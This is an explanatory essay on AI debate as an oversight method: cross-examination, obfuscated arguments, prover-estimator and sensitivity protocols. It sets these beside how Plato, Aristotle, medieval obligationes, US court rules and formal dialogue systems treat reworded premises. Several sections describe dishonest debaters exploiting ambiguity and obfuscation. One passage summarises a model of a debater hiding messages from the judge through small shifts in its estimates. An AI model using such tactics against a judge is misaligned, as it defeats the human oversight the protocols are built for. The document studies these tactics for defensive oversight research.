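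This rule works well when the defender needs $C$. If the dishonest debater in the iceberg debate won't say whether the displacement increases, they have no support for the claim that the water spills over. Both debaters in these games have to argue for an answer, so one who refuses every question has no case. The rule is also fair to an honest defender who objects to loaded wording, since they lose only a claim they didn't want to make.

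In a refutation by contradiction, however, the attacker is the one who needs $C$. If the defender in the tax-relief dialogue calls "a deficit results in a fine" badly framed, they are not allowed to rely on it afterwards, but they don't want to, and the attacker still lacks the premise.

The rule does help against a defender who later relies on the statement they refused to affirm. For example, they might argue that the next government will keep the deficit small because it would otherwise be fined. The attacker can then quote their earlier refusal to affirm that connection.

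An attacker who can't get $C$ as a concession can still assert it and argue for it. In the structured format, the defender must then object or let it stand, and an objection can become the subject of the next round. The attacker may well win that round, but only by persuading the judge about deficits and fines, which a contradiction would have made unnecessary. It is also unclear what the judge should conclude if the defender lets the claim stand. The team told judges to take missing objections into account but was fairly sure its instructions were wrong, because a debater may have tactical reasons for not objecting.

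### From PSPACE to NEXP

The team also had a theoretical argument for cross-examination. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE when a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. The team claimed that cross-examination extends this result to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is probably larger. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

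Ambiguity is one reason the original game can't go beyond PSPACE. Some computations with $2^n$ steps use too much memory to describe in full to the judge. In a debate about one of these, the dishonest debater claims a false final state and supports it with a claim about the state halfway through. If the judge could read whole states, the honest debater would point to the half that contains the error, and repeated halving would lead to a single wrong step. But the debaters can only describe the states roughly. After two rounds, they are arguing about a stretch from $X$ through $Y$ to $Z$, with all three described vaguely. Exponentially many versions of $Y$ may fit some version of $X$, and exponentially many may fit some version of $Z$, even if no version fits both. Each half looks fine alone, much like the two claims about primes, and the honest debater can't find the bad half with any manageable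 number of questions.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start, for any single bit of any state of the computation. If such copies tend to give the same answer, the dishonest debater has in effect committed to all of it, and the honest debater can trace the error to one step that the judge can read. If the dishonest debater then changes a bit to make that step look right, the honest debater asks for the bit again several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

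The argument assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the honest one knows how the dishonest one would answer. Barnes told Filan that assuming unlimited computing power is obviously unreasonable. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the gain largely disappears without it. If the debaters can only run polynomial-length computations, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, a class in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a fast randomised algorithm can check.

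Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a very large product of two unknown primes, to illustrate the difficulty. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number and none above it. The honest debater can prove that RSA-2048 has factors, and therefore that one of these claims is false, but doesn't know which one. Cross-examination doesn't help, because neither claim is ambiguous and the dishonest debater can repeat both consistently. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and found they could construct similar ones for all the physics questions they were studying.

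*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) later used the name "cross-examination" more narrowly, for a game in which one debater carries out a computation and the other points to a single step for the judge to check. Applied repeatedly, this game lets a debate decide any problem in its reach with a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The result doesn't bear on ambiguous language, because nobody has to ask what a step in a computation meant.

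### "Dog" and "canine"

Even with perfect copies, someone has to decide whether two answers differ. After the team published its method, a reader proposed that the attacker ask the defender and the copy the same yes-or-no question, and win outright if their answers differed. But the reader noted that an attacker could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that even honest copies would disagree.

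A second reader objected that comparing answers takes judgment. If the defender says "dog" and the copy says "canine", the answers should count as the same only where the difference doesn't matter. Whether "dog" amounts to "canine" in a given argument is a linking premise, so using this method to settle a dispute about wording requires settling another dispute about wording.

Yes-or-no questions avoid this comparison but catch fewer tricks. The second reader gave the example of a game in which one player thinks of a word and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A cheat can keep switching to a new word that fits all the answers so far. Asking both the player and an earlier copy of the player for the word would expose the switch, but that is an open question, so someone has to compare the replies. A defender can also dispute the wording of a yes-or-no question, for example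 by objecting to the word "dog" and declining to answer.

The researchers thought some dishonest strategy might break cross-examination, and expected that such a strategy would involve "some amount of evasion and inconsistency". They also worried that training might never settle on a stable way to play. Cross-examination gives a debater reason to coordinate with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model, and the researchers thought that this game has no equilibrium.

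### Judging which answer is better

By late 2020 the team had also changed the judge's task from deciding whether a claim is true to deciding which of two answers to a question is better. Barnes and Christiano give the example of "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false because France has no king. Under the new rules, each debater supplies several subquestions with answers, and the opponent can propose different answers to them.

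This change makes it riskier to refuse a premise without offering an alternative. The attacker can ask what follows from a deficit and answer "a fine". If the defender says only that "follows from" is badly worded, the judge will probably prefer the attacker's answer, which at least addresses the question. A defender with a real objection can put it into their own answer, such as "Brussels may impose a fine but usually doesn't", which the judge may prefer to the attacker's.

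The attacker still doesn't get a concession. The judge has found only that "a fine" is better than the defender's answer, and the better of two answers can be wrong. The attacker also needs all the premises to hold together to show a contradiction. With the probabilities from the earlier example, each of the four tax-relief statements is 75% likely and might beat any rival answer, but one of the four is certain to be false.

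Comparing answers also put debaters who honestly expressed uncertainty at a disadvantage. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one might say 99.99%. A judge who simply prefers whoever was closer to the outcome will pick the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score each debater on the probability they gave to the actual outcome. With a logarithmic score, if 98 out of a hundred such claims are true, the overconfident debater gains a total of about 2 points relative to the honest one on the true claims and loses about 10.6 on the two false ones.

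The 2020 rules dealt with two other disputes about wording. A debater could make claims that were each correct but together suggested something false. The team added a standing question to each round, asking which answer was better given everything said in that round, so that the opponent could challenge the suggestion directly. To settle disagreements about what the original physics problem meant, the team appointed a "question-definer", who didn't see the debate and ruled only on the problem's wording, not on terms the debaters introduced later.

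### Protocols from 2025 and 2026

More recent theoretical work has focused on obfuscated arguments. Its protocols give a debater almost no chance to refuse a premise, but they assume that every claim already has a definite meaning.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a game first released in 2025 and since corrected for an error in the main theorem. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, has to give each subclaim a probability and can't accept, reject or reword it. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues from there until human judgment settles the final subclaim.

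Bob therefore has to hedge, which in ordinary debate is a way to get around a premise. Suppose that Alice gives ten subclaims, all of which she needs, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but can't tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. His doubts add up to 1, the minimum under Edgington's rule for someone who is sure that the conclusion is wrong. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. This disadvantages honest provers whose arguments are correct but fragile, because Alice can count on winning with a correct argument only if small changes in the probabilities of her subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion.

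*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) turns this requirement into a rule of play. Alice must say whether each of her subclaims is true or false. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round, with probabilities computed from the structure of the argument. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. In the paper's example, Alice says that a majority of the papers in a field support some claim. If she says that two-thirds do when in fact no majority does, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, her argument is too sensitive, because a single error could overturn the majority.

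By this measure, an argument that depends on all $n$ of its subclaims has a sensitivity of $n$. The two-thirds majority has a sensitivity of 4. So does the tax-relief refutation when set out in this form, because it depends on all four of its statements. A refutation with a hundred premises has a sensitivity of 100 and would probably fail the test. The chance of catching a false claim also falls with each round. At a sensitivity of 4, Bob is only guaranteed to catch one in 64 false claims after three rounds, so the debaters have to repeat the debate many times.

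Both protocols represent a claim as a string of bits with one correct answer, yes or no. They treat human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns a single bit. Neither guarantee depends on how claims are worded, but wording matters once people supply the judgments. Suppose that Alice splits "five primes up to 10" into the two smaller counts. A person might approve the split, assuming that "between" counts 5 only once. Later, when asked only whether there are two primes between 5 and 10, the same person might include 5 and say yes, so Alice would win with a false claim. The definitions that Li and colleagues use exclude this case, because correct answers to the parts of an approved split must give the correct answer to the whole. People can meet that condition only if they read each phrase the same way both times. The protocol may reject a split that is hard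 to verify, which would help if the judge noticed the ambiguity.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues include one step that resembles questioning a copy. In the final round, the protocol gets the relevant piece of Alice's proof by running her without showing her the earlier debate, so she can't tailor it to how the debate went. This keeps her evidence fixed, but the proof is a string of bits, and the step doesn't settle what an English phrase means.

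*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a debater who makes only correct claims but uses some freedom in how to present them to influence the judge. For example, if the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, the debater can establish that it is while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge was not asked about.

Their mathematical model is much narrower than the example. Each claim in it is the debater's estimate of the probability that the next bit in the record of a computation will be 1. The debater conveys a hidden message by shifting these estimates slightly up or down. The opponent can challenge an estimate, which the judge then checks by sampling. Holland and colleagues prove that sufficiently small shifts leave the debater's chance of winning almost unchanged, while the information they reveal builds up from round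 to round. Their limit on the size of a safe shift is at most 1/2400, so revealing much this way would take a very long debate. They also show that the opponent can catch a persistent shift by challenging the average error over many rounds. The model includes nothing like calling a tax relief a "giveaway", and they did not test it on language models.

As evidence from actual debates, Li and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that measured whether debate helps a judge reach the right verdict. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment dealt with ambiguity by requiring each debater to keep to a broader stance. That was a sensible precaution, but because it kept debaters from exploiting ambiguity, the experiment can't show how well that tactic would have worked.

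## When have the rules of disputation and of courts let an answerer refuse the wording?

In the physics debates, the OpenAI team told one debater in each pair to be dishonest, so it knew whose objections to wording were excuses. Nobody knows this at the start of an ordinary disputation or trial. Someone who refuses to answer a question as worded may be hiding something, or may have noticed that every answer the rules allow would be false. Philosophers and lawyers have written about both since Plato.

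### Socrates and the missing qualifications

In Plato's *Euthydemus*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1924, the sophist Euthydemus sets out to prove that Socrates knows everything and always has. (Sophists were paid teachers, and many taught argument.) Euthydemus is the attacker and Socrates, for once, is the defender.

Euthydemus asks whether Socrates knows things with that by which he has knowledge. Socrates says yes, and asks whether Euthydemus means the soul. Euthydemus tells him he should be ashamed to ask a question when it is his turn to answer. Socrates asks what he should do when he can't tell what the question is, and Euthydemus tells him to answer whatever meaning he finds in it. Socrates says he might then answer a question nobody asked, and that he won't reply until he understands the question. Euthydemus calls him a "hopeless old dotard", and Socrates gives in.

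The proof works by getting rid of two qualifications:

1. Euthydemus asks whether Socrates always knows by the same means. "Always, whenever I know," says Socrates. Euthydemus objects to the addition, and Socrates withdraws "whenever".
2. Euthydemus asks whether he knows everything by this means. Everything "that I know", says Socrates, and offers to withdraw this too. Euthydemus now tells him to keep his words, and asks only whether he could know all things if he did not know everything. Socrates says that would be surprising. Euthydemus announces that Socrates has admitted to knowing all things.

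Let $K(x,t)$ mean that Socrates knows $x$ at time $t$, and $S(x,t)$ that he knows $x$ at $t$ by means of his soul. His qualified answers amount to

$$\forall x\,\forall t\,\big(K(x,t) \to S(x,t)\big)$$

and without the qualifications they become

$$\forall x\,\forall t\; S(x,t)$$

The first could be true of someone who knows only one thing. The second implies that Socrates knows everything at every time, and Euthydemus adds that this includes the time before heaven and earth existed.

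Socrates is right to add his qualifications, because they state the condition under which his answer is true. A plain "no" would also have been wrong, since it would suggest that he sometimes knows things by some other means. Euthydemus cheats in two ways. He first makes Socrates withdraw "whenever", so the unqualified statement does enter the commitment store. He then ignores "that I know", which is still on the record when he draws his conclusion. Nobody could know all things without knowing everything, but it doesn't follow that Socrates knows all things. An exact record of Socrates' words would have exposed the second trick but not the first.

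Socrates escapes the argument by asking where he learned that good men are unjust. "Nowhere," says Euthydemus's brother Dionysodorus, which means there is something Socrates doesn't know. Euthydemus scolds his brother for spoiling the argument. Dionysodorus then interrupts to ask whether he himself is Euthydemus's brother, and when Socrates puts off the question, accuses him of running away and refusing to answer.

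### Protagoras and the converse

Socrates is the attacker in Plato's *Protagoras*, also in Lamb's 1924 translation. Protagoras, the most famous of the sophists, holds that courage is very different from the other parts of virtue. As evidence he says that many people are unjust, dissolute and ignorant and yet outstandingly courageous. Socrates argues that courage is wisdom, using these concessions:

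- Courageous men are bold.
- People with the relevant knowledge, such as trained divers and horsemen, are bolder than people without it.
- Some people without the knowledge are bold too, but they are out of their senses and not courageous.

Socrates infers that the wisest are the boldest and, being the boldest, the most courageous. Protagoras objects that Socrates has misremembered his answer. He had agreed that the courageous are bold, but nobody had asked him whether the bold are courageous, and he would have said that not all of them are. By the same method, he says, Socrates could prove that wisdom is strength, since the strong are powerful and people who know how to wrestle are more powerful than people who don't.

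Protagoras conceded that all courageous people are bold, but Socrates used the converse, that all bold people are courageous. Protagoras is right that the converse doesn't follow from what he conceded. He had also effectively denied it already, by saying that bold people without knowledge are not courageous.

The record supports him less clearly than he suggests, though. Just before the conclusion, Socrates asked what he meant by courageous men, "Surely the same as bold men?", and Protagoras said that he still did. If "the same as" expresses an identity, he agreed both that the courageous are bold and that the bold are courageous. But that would contradict what he had just said about the people who are out of their senses. His "still" suggests he thought he was repeating his first concession, and the fairer reading is probably that he was.

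His objection also saves less than it seems to. The statements he did concede support another refutation, which doesn't need the converse:

$$C \to B, \qquad (B \wedge \neg K) \to \neg C \quad \text{together imply} \quad C \to K$$

If courageous people are bold, and bold people without knowledge are not courageous, then all courageous people have knowledge. That conflicts with Protagoras's evidence that some very ignorant people are outstandingly courageous. Socrates would still need two more premises. One is that the remark about people out of their senses covered everyone who is bold without knowledge. The other is that the "ignorant" people in the original claim lack the sort of knowledge divers and horsemen have. Protagoras could dispute either premise, but he would then be arguing about courage rather than about what he had said.

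Socrates drops the argument and asks whether things are good in so far as they are pleasant. Protagoras won't give an answer as absolute as the question. He thinks it safer, "with a view not merely to my present answer" but also to the rest of his life, to say that some pleasant things are not good. Euthydemus would have told him to drop the qualification, but Socrates restates the question as whether pleasure itself is a good thing, and they agree to examine it.

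Even Socrates loses patience with some distinctions. Later in the conversation he begs Prodicus, a sophist who liked to separate near-synonyms, to answer the sense of the question, whether he prefers the word "pleasant", "delightful" or "enjoyable". Prodicus laughs and agrees. Euthydemus had also told Socrates to answer the meaning, but Socrates, unlike Prodicus, didn't know what he was being asked.

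### Aristotle's rules for the defender

Aristotle, in *Topics*, a handbook for question-and-answer contests of this kind, gives the defender a rule for each sort of question:

- If the question is unclear, the defender may say "I do not understand" and need not answer yes or no.
- If it has several senses and is true in all of them, or false in all of them, the defender should answer plainly.
- If it is true in one sense and false in another, the defender should say so, and say which is which.
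- If the defender notices the ambiguity only when the attacker uses the other sense, the defender should say that they had the first sense in view when they agreed.
- If it is clear and simple, the defender must answer yes or no.

Under the second rule, a defender can't reject a statement merely because it is ambiguous. In the tax-relief dialogue, the defender can reject "a fine rules out a durable relief" only if they think it is false in one of the two senses of "durable."

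The third and fourth rules both let the defender draw a distinction, but Aristotle prefers that they do it early. If the defender waits, it is unclear whether they saw the ambiguity when they answered, because a defender who missed it and one who kept it in reserve will say the same thing at the end. Since no one can go back and question the defender as they were when they answered, an early distinction is the best evidence of what they meant.

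Aristotle's treatise on sophistical refutations, a catalogue of dishonest arguers' tricks, gives an example of what happens to a defender who doesn't distinguish between the senses of a phrase. The attacker asks whether what belongs to the Athenians is their property, and the defender says yes. The attacker adds that the same goes for other cases, then argues that since man belongs to the animal kingdom, man is the property of the animal kingdom. "Belongs to" meant ownership in the case of the Athenians and membership in the case of the animal kingdom.

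In that treatise he compares an ambiguous question to two questions asked as one. Suppose someone asks whether Coriscus and Callias are at home. Even if both are, so that "yes" is true, he thinks the defender shouldn't give a single answer, because doing so is "the death of discussion". That is stricter than the *Topics*, which allows a plain answer when the statement is true in every sense. The *Topics* rule seems better for a judge with limited time, since drawing a distinction that doesn't change the answer only makes the exchange longer.

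Aristotle lets an attacker demand a yes or no only once the question is clear. He complains that the questioners of his day put their questions so badly that defenders had to add corrections. But he doesn't require the attacker to set out the different senses of a question, because the attacker may not have noticed the ambiguity, and explaining every sense in advance would be teaching the defender rather than testing them. The defender therefore has to watch for ambiguities. Everyone has the right to draw a distinction, so it is a mistake to agree to an ambiguous question without drawing one. A defender who makes this mistake will look refuted, even if they haven't been.

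He notes that honest people often don't use their right to object to ambiguous questions. Such questions are so common that a defender who objected to each one would seem obstructive, so some defenders keep quiet and are led into a paradox. He tells defenders not to hesitate to object.

He also recognizes the abuse, observing that defenders often draw a distinction just as they are about to lose. Some of his own advice is hardly better. Where opinion on a subject is divided, he recommends changing the terminology, because the audience won't suspect a trick and the position becomes irrefutable. He also suggests that, even against an unambiguous conclusion, the defender claim the attacker has denied only the name and not the fact, which amounts to calling the disagreement verbal. He justifies this by saying that a contentious opponent only appears to refute, so the defender's aim is to dispel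 the appearance, but the same advice would work just as well against a sound refutation.

### Medieval obligationes

In the medieval disputations called *obligationes* (Latin for "obligations"), the defender had very little freedom over the replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* describes how these exercises, widespread in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, gave the defender explicit duties. In the most common kind, *positio*, the attacker puts forward a starting statement, the *positum*, which is usually false. The defender can refuse it at this point, but a defender who admits it must uphold it until the attacker ends the exercise, and must concede, deny or doubt each further statement.

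Walter Burley's rules, which were roughly the standard ones, determine each reply:

1. If the statement follows from the positum together with the defender's earlier replies, the defender must concede it. (A denial counts as accepting the opposite.)
2. If it conflicts with them, the defender must deny it.
3. Otherwise the defender answers from what they know of the facts, and doubts the statement if they don't know.

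The tax-relief argument has a different outcome under these rules. Suppose the defender knows that all three conditionals are true, and the positum is that there will be durable tax relief.

| The attacker's statement | Required reply | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A durable relief produces a deficit. | concede | the positum doesn't settle it, and it is true |
| There will be a deficit. | concede | it follows |
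| A deficit results in a fine. | concede | nothing so far settles it, and it is true |
| There will be a fine. | concede | it follows |
| A fine rules out a durable relief. | deny | it conflicts with the relief and the fine |

The defender has to deny the last statement despite knowing it is true. If the attacker had begun with it, the defender would have conceded it and later had to deny that a deficit results in a fine. A defender who follows Burley's rules from a possible positum never has to concede an inconsistent set of statements, so the attacker wins only if the defender makes a mistake. The exercise tests whether the defender can stay consistent and doesn't establish anything about taxes.

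Roger Swyneshed, writing in the early 1330s, proposed that only the positum should count, not the earlier replies. The defender would then concede all three conditionals and the relief, which can't all be true. Swyneshed accepted this. Under his rules, an attacker who points out the contradiction has not shown that the defender did anything wrong.

To stay consistent, Burley's defender has to accept some very artificial statements. Suppose the attacker proposes "either there will be no durable relief or the moon is made of cheese". A defender in an ordinary debate would ask why the two claims were joined, but Burley's defender knows the first is true and so must concede the whole statement. The attacker then proposes that the moon is made of cheese. This follows from the positum and the concession, so the defender must concede it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that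 an attacker who starts from a known falsehood can use this method to extract any statement compatible with it.

None of Burley's three replies lets the defender separate two senses of a word. Medieval disputants outside these exercises had a standard reply for this, *distinguo* ("I distinguish"), and modern formal models of dialogue have rules for it. Ambiguity can make it impossible to say which reply is correct. Suppose the positum in the last line of the table is about a relief that stays in the tax code, while the statement about the fine is about what households keep. The two then no longer conflict, and the defender should concede the statement instead of denying it. The treatises separated statements in the game from discussion about them, and an attacker could call a time-out to point out a mistake. A complaint about wording would most naturally belong in that discussion.

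In another kind of exercise, *institutio*, the parties change what words mean. If they agree to call a tail a leg, and the defender is asked how many legs a lion has, he could say five, because the new meaning includes the tail, or four, because replies should follow what words mean outside the exercise. The choice affects which statements follow from which, so the parties have to settle whether the new meaning applies to the replies before they can tell a correct reply from a mistake.

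*Paul of Venice on Obligations* describes rules under which the exchange ends, and the defender fails, as soon as the defender grants something inconsistent with the statement they agreed to uphold or breaks another rule.

### Requests for admission

American civil courts have a written procedure that resembles an attacker asking for concessions. *Rule 36. Requests for Admission* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one party to a lawsuit send the other a list of statements and ask it to admit that they are true. The statements can be about facts, opinions or how the law applies to the facts. If the other party admits a statement, the first party doesn't have to prove it at trial.

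The other party normally has 30 days to reply, and anything it doesn't answer or object to in that time counts as admitted. It can admit the statement, deny it or explain in detail why it can't truthfully do either. It can say it doesn't know only if it has made a reasonable inquiry and still can't tell. It can also object to the request, but it must give its grounds, and disagreement between the parties about the matter isn't sufficient.

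Two further requirements apply to disputes about wording. A denial "must fairly respond to the substance of the matter", so a party can't deny a statement over a detail that makes no difference. When good faith requires a party to qualify its answer, it must specify the part it admits and deny or qualify the rest.

Suppose the tax dispute reached a court and the attacker asked the defender to admit that a deficit results in a fine. "I wouldn't put it that way" would not be an adequate answer. The defender could reply, "Admitted that a deficit allows Brussels to impose a fine; otherwise denied." This is the same rewording as in the tax-relief dialogue, but now the defender has to say which part of the original they reject. The attacker still doesn't have the premise, but knows which linking premise to prove.

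If the attacker thinks an answer is inadequate, they can ask the court to rule on it. A court that finds the answer doesn't comply can order either that the matter is admitted or that the party serve a better answer. In *Aprile Horse Transportation, Inc. v. Prestige Delivery Systems, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky considered such a motion about 28 answers. It granted the motion for 24 but ordered only two matters admitted.

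Before 1970 the rule didn't provide for this ruling, and some courts automatically treated a defective answer as an admission. The committee that revised the rule thought this could cause unfair surprise, because a party that believed it had denied something might learn only at trial that it had made a binding admission. Since it can be hard to tell whether a denial is specific enough, neither side would know before trial what it had to prove.

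Under the revised rule, an admission conclusively settles the matter, but only for that lawsuit. The committee made admissions binding because the party who obtained one would otherwise have to prepare to prove the matter. The court can still let the party who made an admission withdraw or amend it if this would help to decide the case on its merits and the court isn't persuaded that the change would prejudice the party who relied on it.

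### Bronston's Swiss bank account

Samuel Bronston owned a film company that had 37 bank accounts in five countries in 1962. The company later sought an arrangement with its creditors, and in June 1966 a lawyer questioned Bronston under oath about its assets. The lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston answered, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

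This was true. But Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and moved more than $180,000 through it. He no longer had it when he testified, so his first answer was true too. The lawyer went on to other questions. Prosecutors later charged Bronston with perjury, a jury convicted him, and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a deliberate half-truth can be a lie by "negative implication".

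The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, accepted that in casual conversation a listener might well take the answer to mean that Bronston had never had a personal account. But the perjury statute applies to a witness who *states* something he doesn't believe, and Bronston had only implied it. Burger wrote that the lawyer should have noticed that the answer didn't fit the question and asked another, because "the burden is on the questioner to pin the witness down".

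Burger was also concerned about honest witnesses, noting that under the pressure of questioning even the most earnest often give answers that don't quite fit, because they misunderstand the question or read too much or too little into it. If juries could convict by guessing whether such an answer was meant to mislead, people might be afraid to testify. The hearing was about the assets of Bronston's company, and Bronston argued that the question was unclear. Burger said this point was not free from doubt, but he decided the case assuming that the lawyer had clearly asked about personal accounts. He also allowed that Bronston's answers may have been "shrewdly calculated to evade".

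The ruling doesn't protect every answer that is true in some sense. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a person who enters a store 50 times in a day but says "five" when asked how many times. Burger thought this quite different from Bronston's answer because "five" answers the question, so the questioner has no sign that anything is missing. He doubted that "five" was even technically true, because an answer's truth depends on the question. He also distinguished testimony from fraud, since a fraudster chooses which true statements to present and in what order, while a lawyer largely controls what a witness discloses.

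A federal appeals court soon applied the same reasoning to a badly worded question. In *United States v. E Cook*, as published by OpenJurist, the court had first upheld a perjury conviction and then recalled its judgment after *Bronston*. It could find no meaningful difference between an answer to an ill-phrased question and Bronston's unresponsive answer to a clear one. (President Clinton's 1998 deposition raised a related problem, about a definition fixed in advance.)

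Bronston's answer committed him to a statement about the company. To infer "I never had a personal account" from it, the prosecution needed a premise about what people normally imply, and the Court would not accept such a premise as a basis for perjury. The rule for AI debates of voting against anyone caught in a lie would also miss an answer like Bronston's if the judge counted only literal falsehoods as lies.

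### Who has to be precise?

| Setting | Who must remove an ambiguity | By when | What an evasive answer costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greek question-and-answer contests | the defender | when answering, or at the latest when the attacker uses the other sense | the defender looks refuted, or looks evasive |
| Medieval *institutio* | whoever sets the new meaning | before the replies begin | a reply that breaks the rules can end the exercise |
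| Written requests for admission | the answering party | usually within 30 days | the court may order an admission or a better answer |
| Spoken testimony | the questioning lawyer | in the next question | no perjury conviction if the answer is literally true but unresponsive |

The two court rules put the burden of removing an ambiguity on opposite sides because each puts it on the side that can do so more easily. A party answering a written request has a month to think, usually has a lawyer, and knows which part of the statement it disputes. A witness has a few seconds, while the lawyer chooses the words of every question and can immediately ask another. Aristotle's contests were also spoken, but he gave the burden to the defender, partly because an attacker can't be expected to clear up an ambiguity they haven't seen.

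Burger's rule works only if a further question is easy to ask and likely to get a clear answer. "Did you personally ever have a Swiss account?" would probably have got one from Bronston, but one more question would not have settled the meaning of "displacement" in the iceberg debate. Where the attacker can cross-examine a saved copy, further questions are easy to ask, and it is more reasonable to make the attacker responsible for precision. Otherwise the written rule is the better model, because it makes the defender say which part of the premise they accept.

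The penalties differ partly because perjury is a crime, and it makes sense to require a false statement before punishing anyone for it. A judge who is only deciding a debate can hold an evasive answer against the defender on weaker grounds. But the history of Rule 36 shows why it is risky to treat every inadequate answer as a concession, since the defender may sincerely think they have denied the premise. A debate could copy the revised rule by having the attacker object at once and letting the defender give a better answer before the judge enters the premise in the commitment store. The judge would then have to decide whether the first answer met the substance of the premise, which is hard for someone who knows less about the subject than either debater.

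## How do formal models of dialogue record a reworded or withdrawn premise?

Some logicians have tried to write rules of debate exact enough that anyone can work out, after every move, what each debater is committed to, whereas court rules leave much to the judge. These sets of rules, called formal dialogue systems, greatly simplify real argument, but their designers have to decide what happens to the record when a defender rewords or withdraws a premise.

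### Moves, stores and the demand to resolve

*Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) lists the parts that most of these systems share. Two players take turns, and each has a commitment store. The rules specify which moves the players can make (such as statements, questions, challenges and withdrawals), what each move adds to or removes from each store, and which moves may follow which.

In one of the systems in Hamblin's *Fallacies*, a player withdraws a statement by saying "No commitment" to it. If a player's commitment store contains both a statement and its negation, the other player can say "Resolve", which requires the first player to withdraw one of them. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, gives the example of someone who says they never answer a question. The questioner asks whether that is their answer, gets a yes, and points out the conflict. The speaker resolves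 it by replacing "never" with the hedge "Well, sometimes."

Mackenzie built further systems on Hamblin's work, including DC. Yuan, Moore and Grierson set out rules of this type, which let a participant demand that an opponent resolve a conflict if the opponent's commitments openly contradict each other, or if the opponent has withdrawn or challenged something that follows immediately from them. The second condition covers a defender who, like Carroll's Tortoise, accepts $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" but won't accept $q$. Under DL3, a later system based partly on Mackenzie's, this defender can answer the demand in three ways: by withdrawing $p$, withdrawing the conditional, or stating $q$.

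In DL3, a statement goes into both players' stores as soon as one of them makes it, and it stays in the hearer's store until the hearer denies, withdraws or challenges it. Silence therefore counts as acceptance, so a defender who dislikes the attacker's wording has to object.

None of these rules depends on what the words in a sentence mean, so "A deficit results in a fine" and "a deficit allows Brussels to impose a fine" are two different entries. To replace the first with the second, the defender withdraws the first and states the second at a later turn. The attacker then needs a linking premise.

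The designers could protect the link by using DL3's list of conditionals that nobody may withdraw or challenge. The list is meant for principles of logic. According to *Dialethic Dialogue*, the logician John Woods pointed out that players who disagree about such a principle can't settle it under these rules, because they may not challenge it until they have shown it to be invalid. Mackenzie and Graham Priest had suggested filling the list with whatever principles people actually accept, whether or not logicians consider them valid. Debaters could then add "a relief that ends within a year is not durable". But a defender who disagrees about the word "durable" has no reason to agree to that entry, so the debaters would have the same dispute earlier, over whether to add it.

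### How a defender splits a concession

Hamblin thought that players should handle a complaint about a shifting meaning as a *point of order*, a question about procedure rather than part of the argument about the subject. In *The Presumptions of Meaning*, Macagno (2011) explains the accompanying rule that players may presume a word keeps its meaning throughout an argument, much as a court presumes an accused person is innocent. Anyone who says the meaning has changed has to give reasons.

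Macagno gives an example from 2011, when the Obama administration claimed that it didn't need authorisation from Congress for its military operations in Libya because they were not "hostilities". He argues that the administration had quietly narrowed the word to cover only ground troops, sustained fighting and exchanges of fire. Congress understood it in the usual sense, which includes bombing. Under Hamblin's rule, the objector has to point out the two senses, which is easy here but may not be when a word has no settled use.

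In 1988 Mackenzie proposed rules for a defender who discovers an ambiguity after conceding a premise. He called the move *Distinguo*, after the medieval reply. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (1998) works through a version of it with an argument from Hamblin:

1. All acts that the law prescribes are obligatory.
2. Failure to perform an obligatory act deserves disapproval.
3. Therefore, failure to perform an act that the law prescribes deserves disapproval.

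Suppose the defender has conceded 1 and 2 but won't accept 3. If $A$ stands for "prescribed by law", $B$ for "obligatory" and $C$ for "its non-performance deserves disapproval", the store contains

$$\forall x\,(Ax \to Bx), \qquad \forall x\,(Bx \to Cx)$$

and 3 follows. The defender then says that "obligatory" has a legal sense, $B_1$, and a moral sense, $B_2$, and replaces the two concessions with

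$$\forall x\,(Ax \to B_1x), \qquad \forall x\,(B_2x \to Cx)$$

The original sentences are no longer in the store, and 3 doesn't follow from the new ones. From then on, every statement containing "obligatory" must be labeled with the sense it uses.

Mackenzie concluded that drawing a distinction is rather different from giving a definition, and the example suggests one reason why. A definition would give "obligatory" the same sense in both concessions, and 3 would follow whichever sense it was, so the defender would have to withdraw one of the concessions. A defender who draws a distinction keeps both, and has to say only how to read those two sentences, not what "obligatory" means in general.

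The attacker hasn't necessarily lost. They can accept the distinction and argue for the missing premise, for instance that people are morally obliged to obey the law. They can also say that "obligatory" meant "legally or morally obligatory" in both premises, but they would then have to defend the claim that breaking either kind of obligation deserves disapproval.

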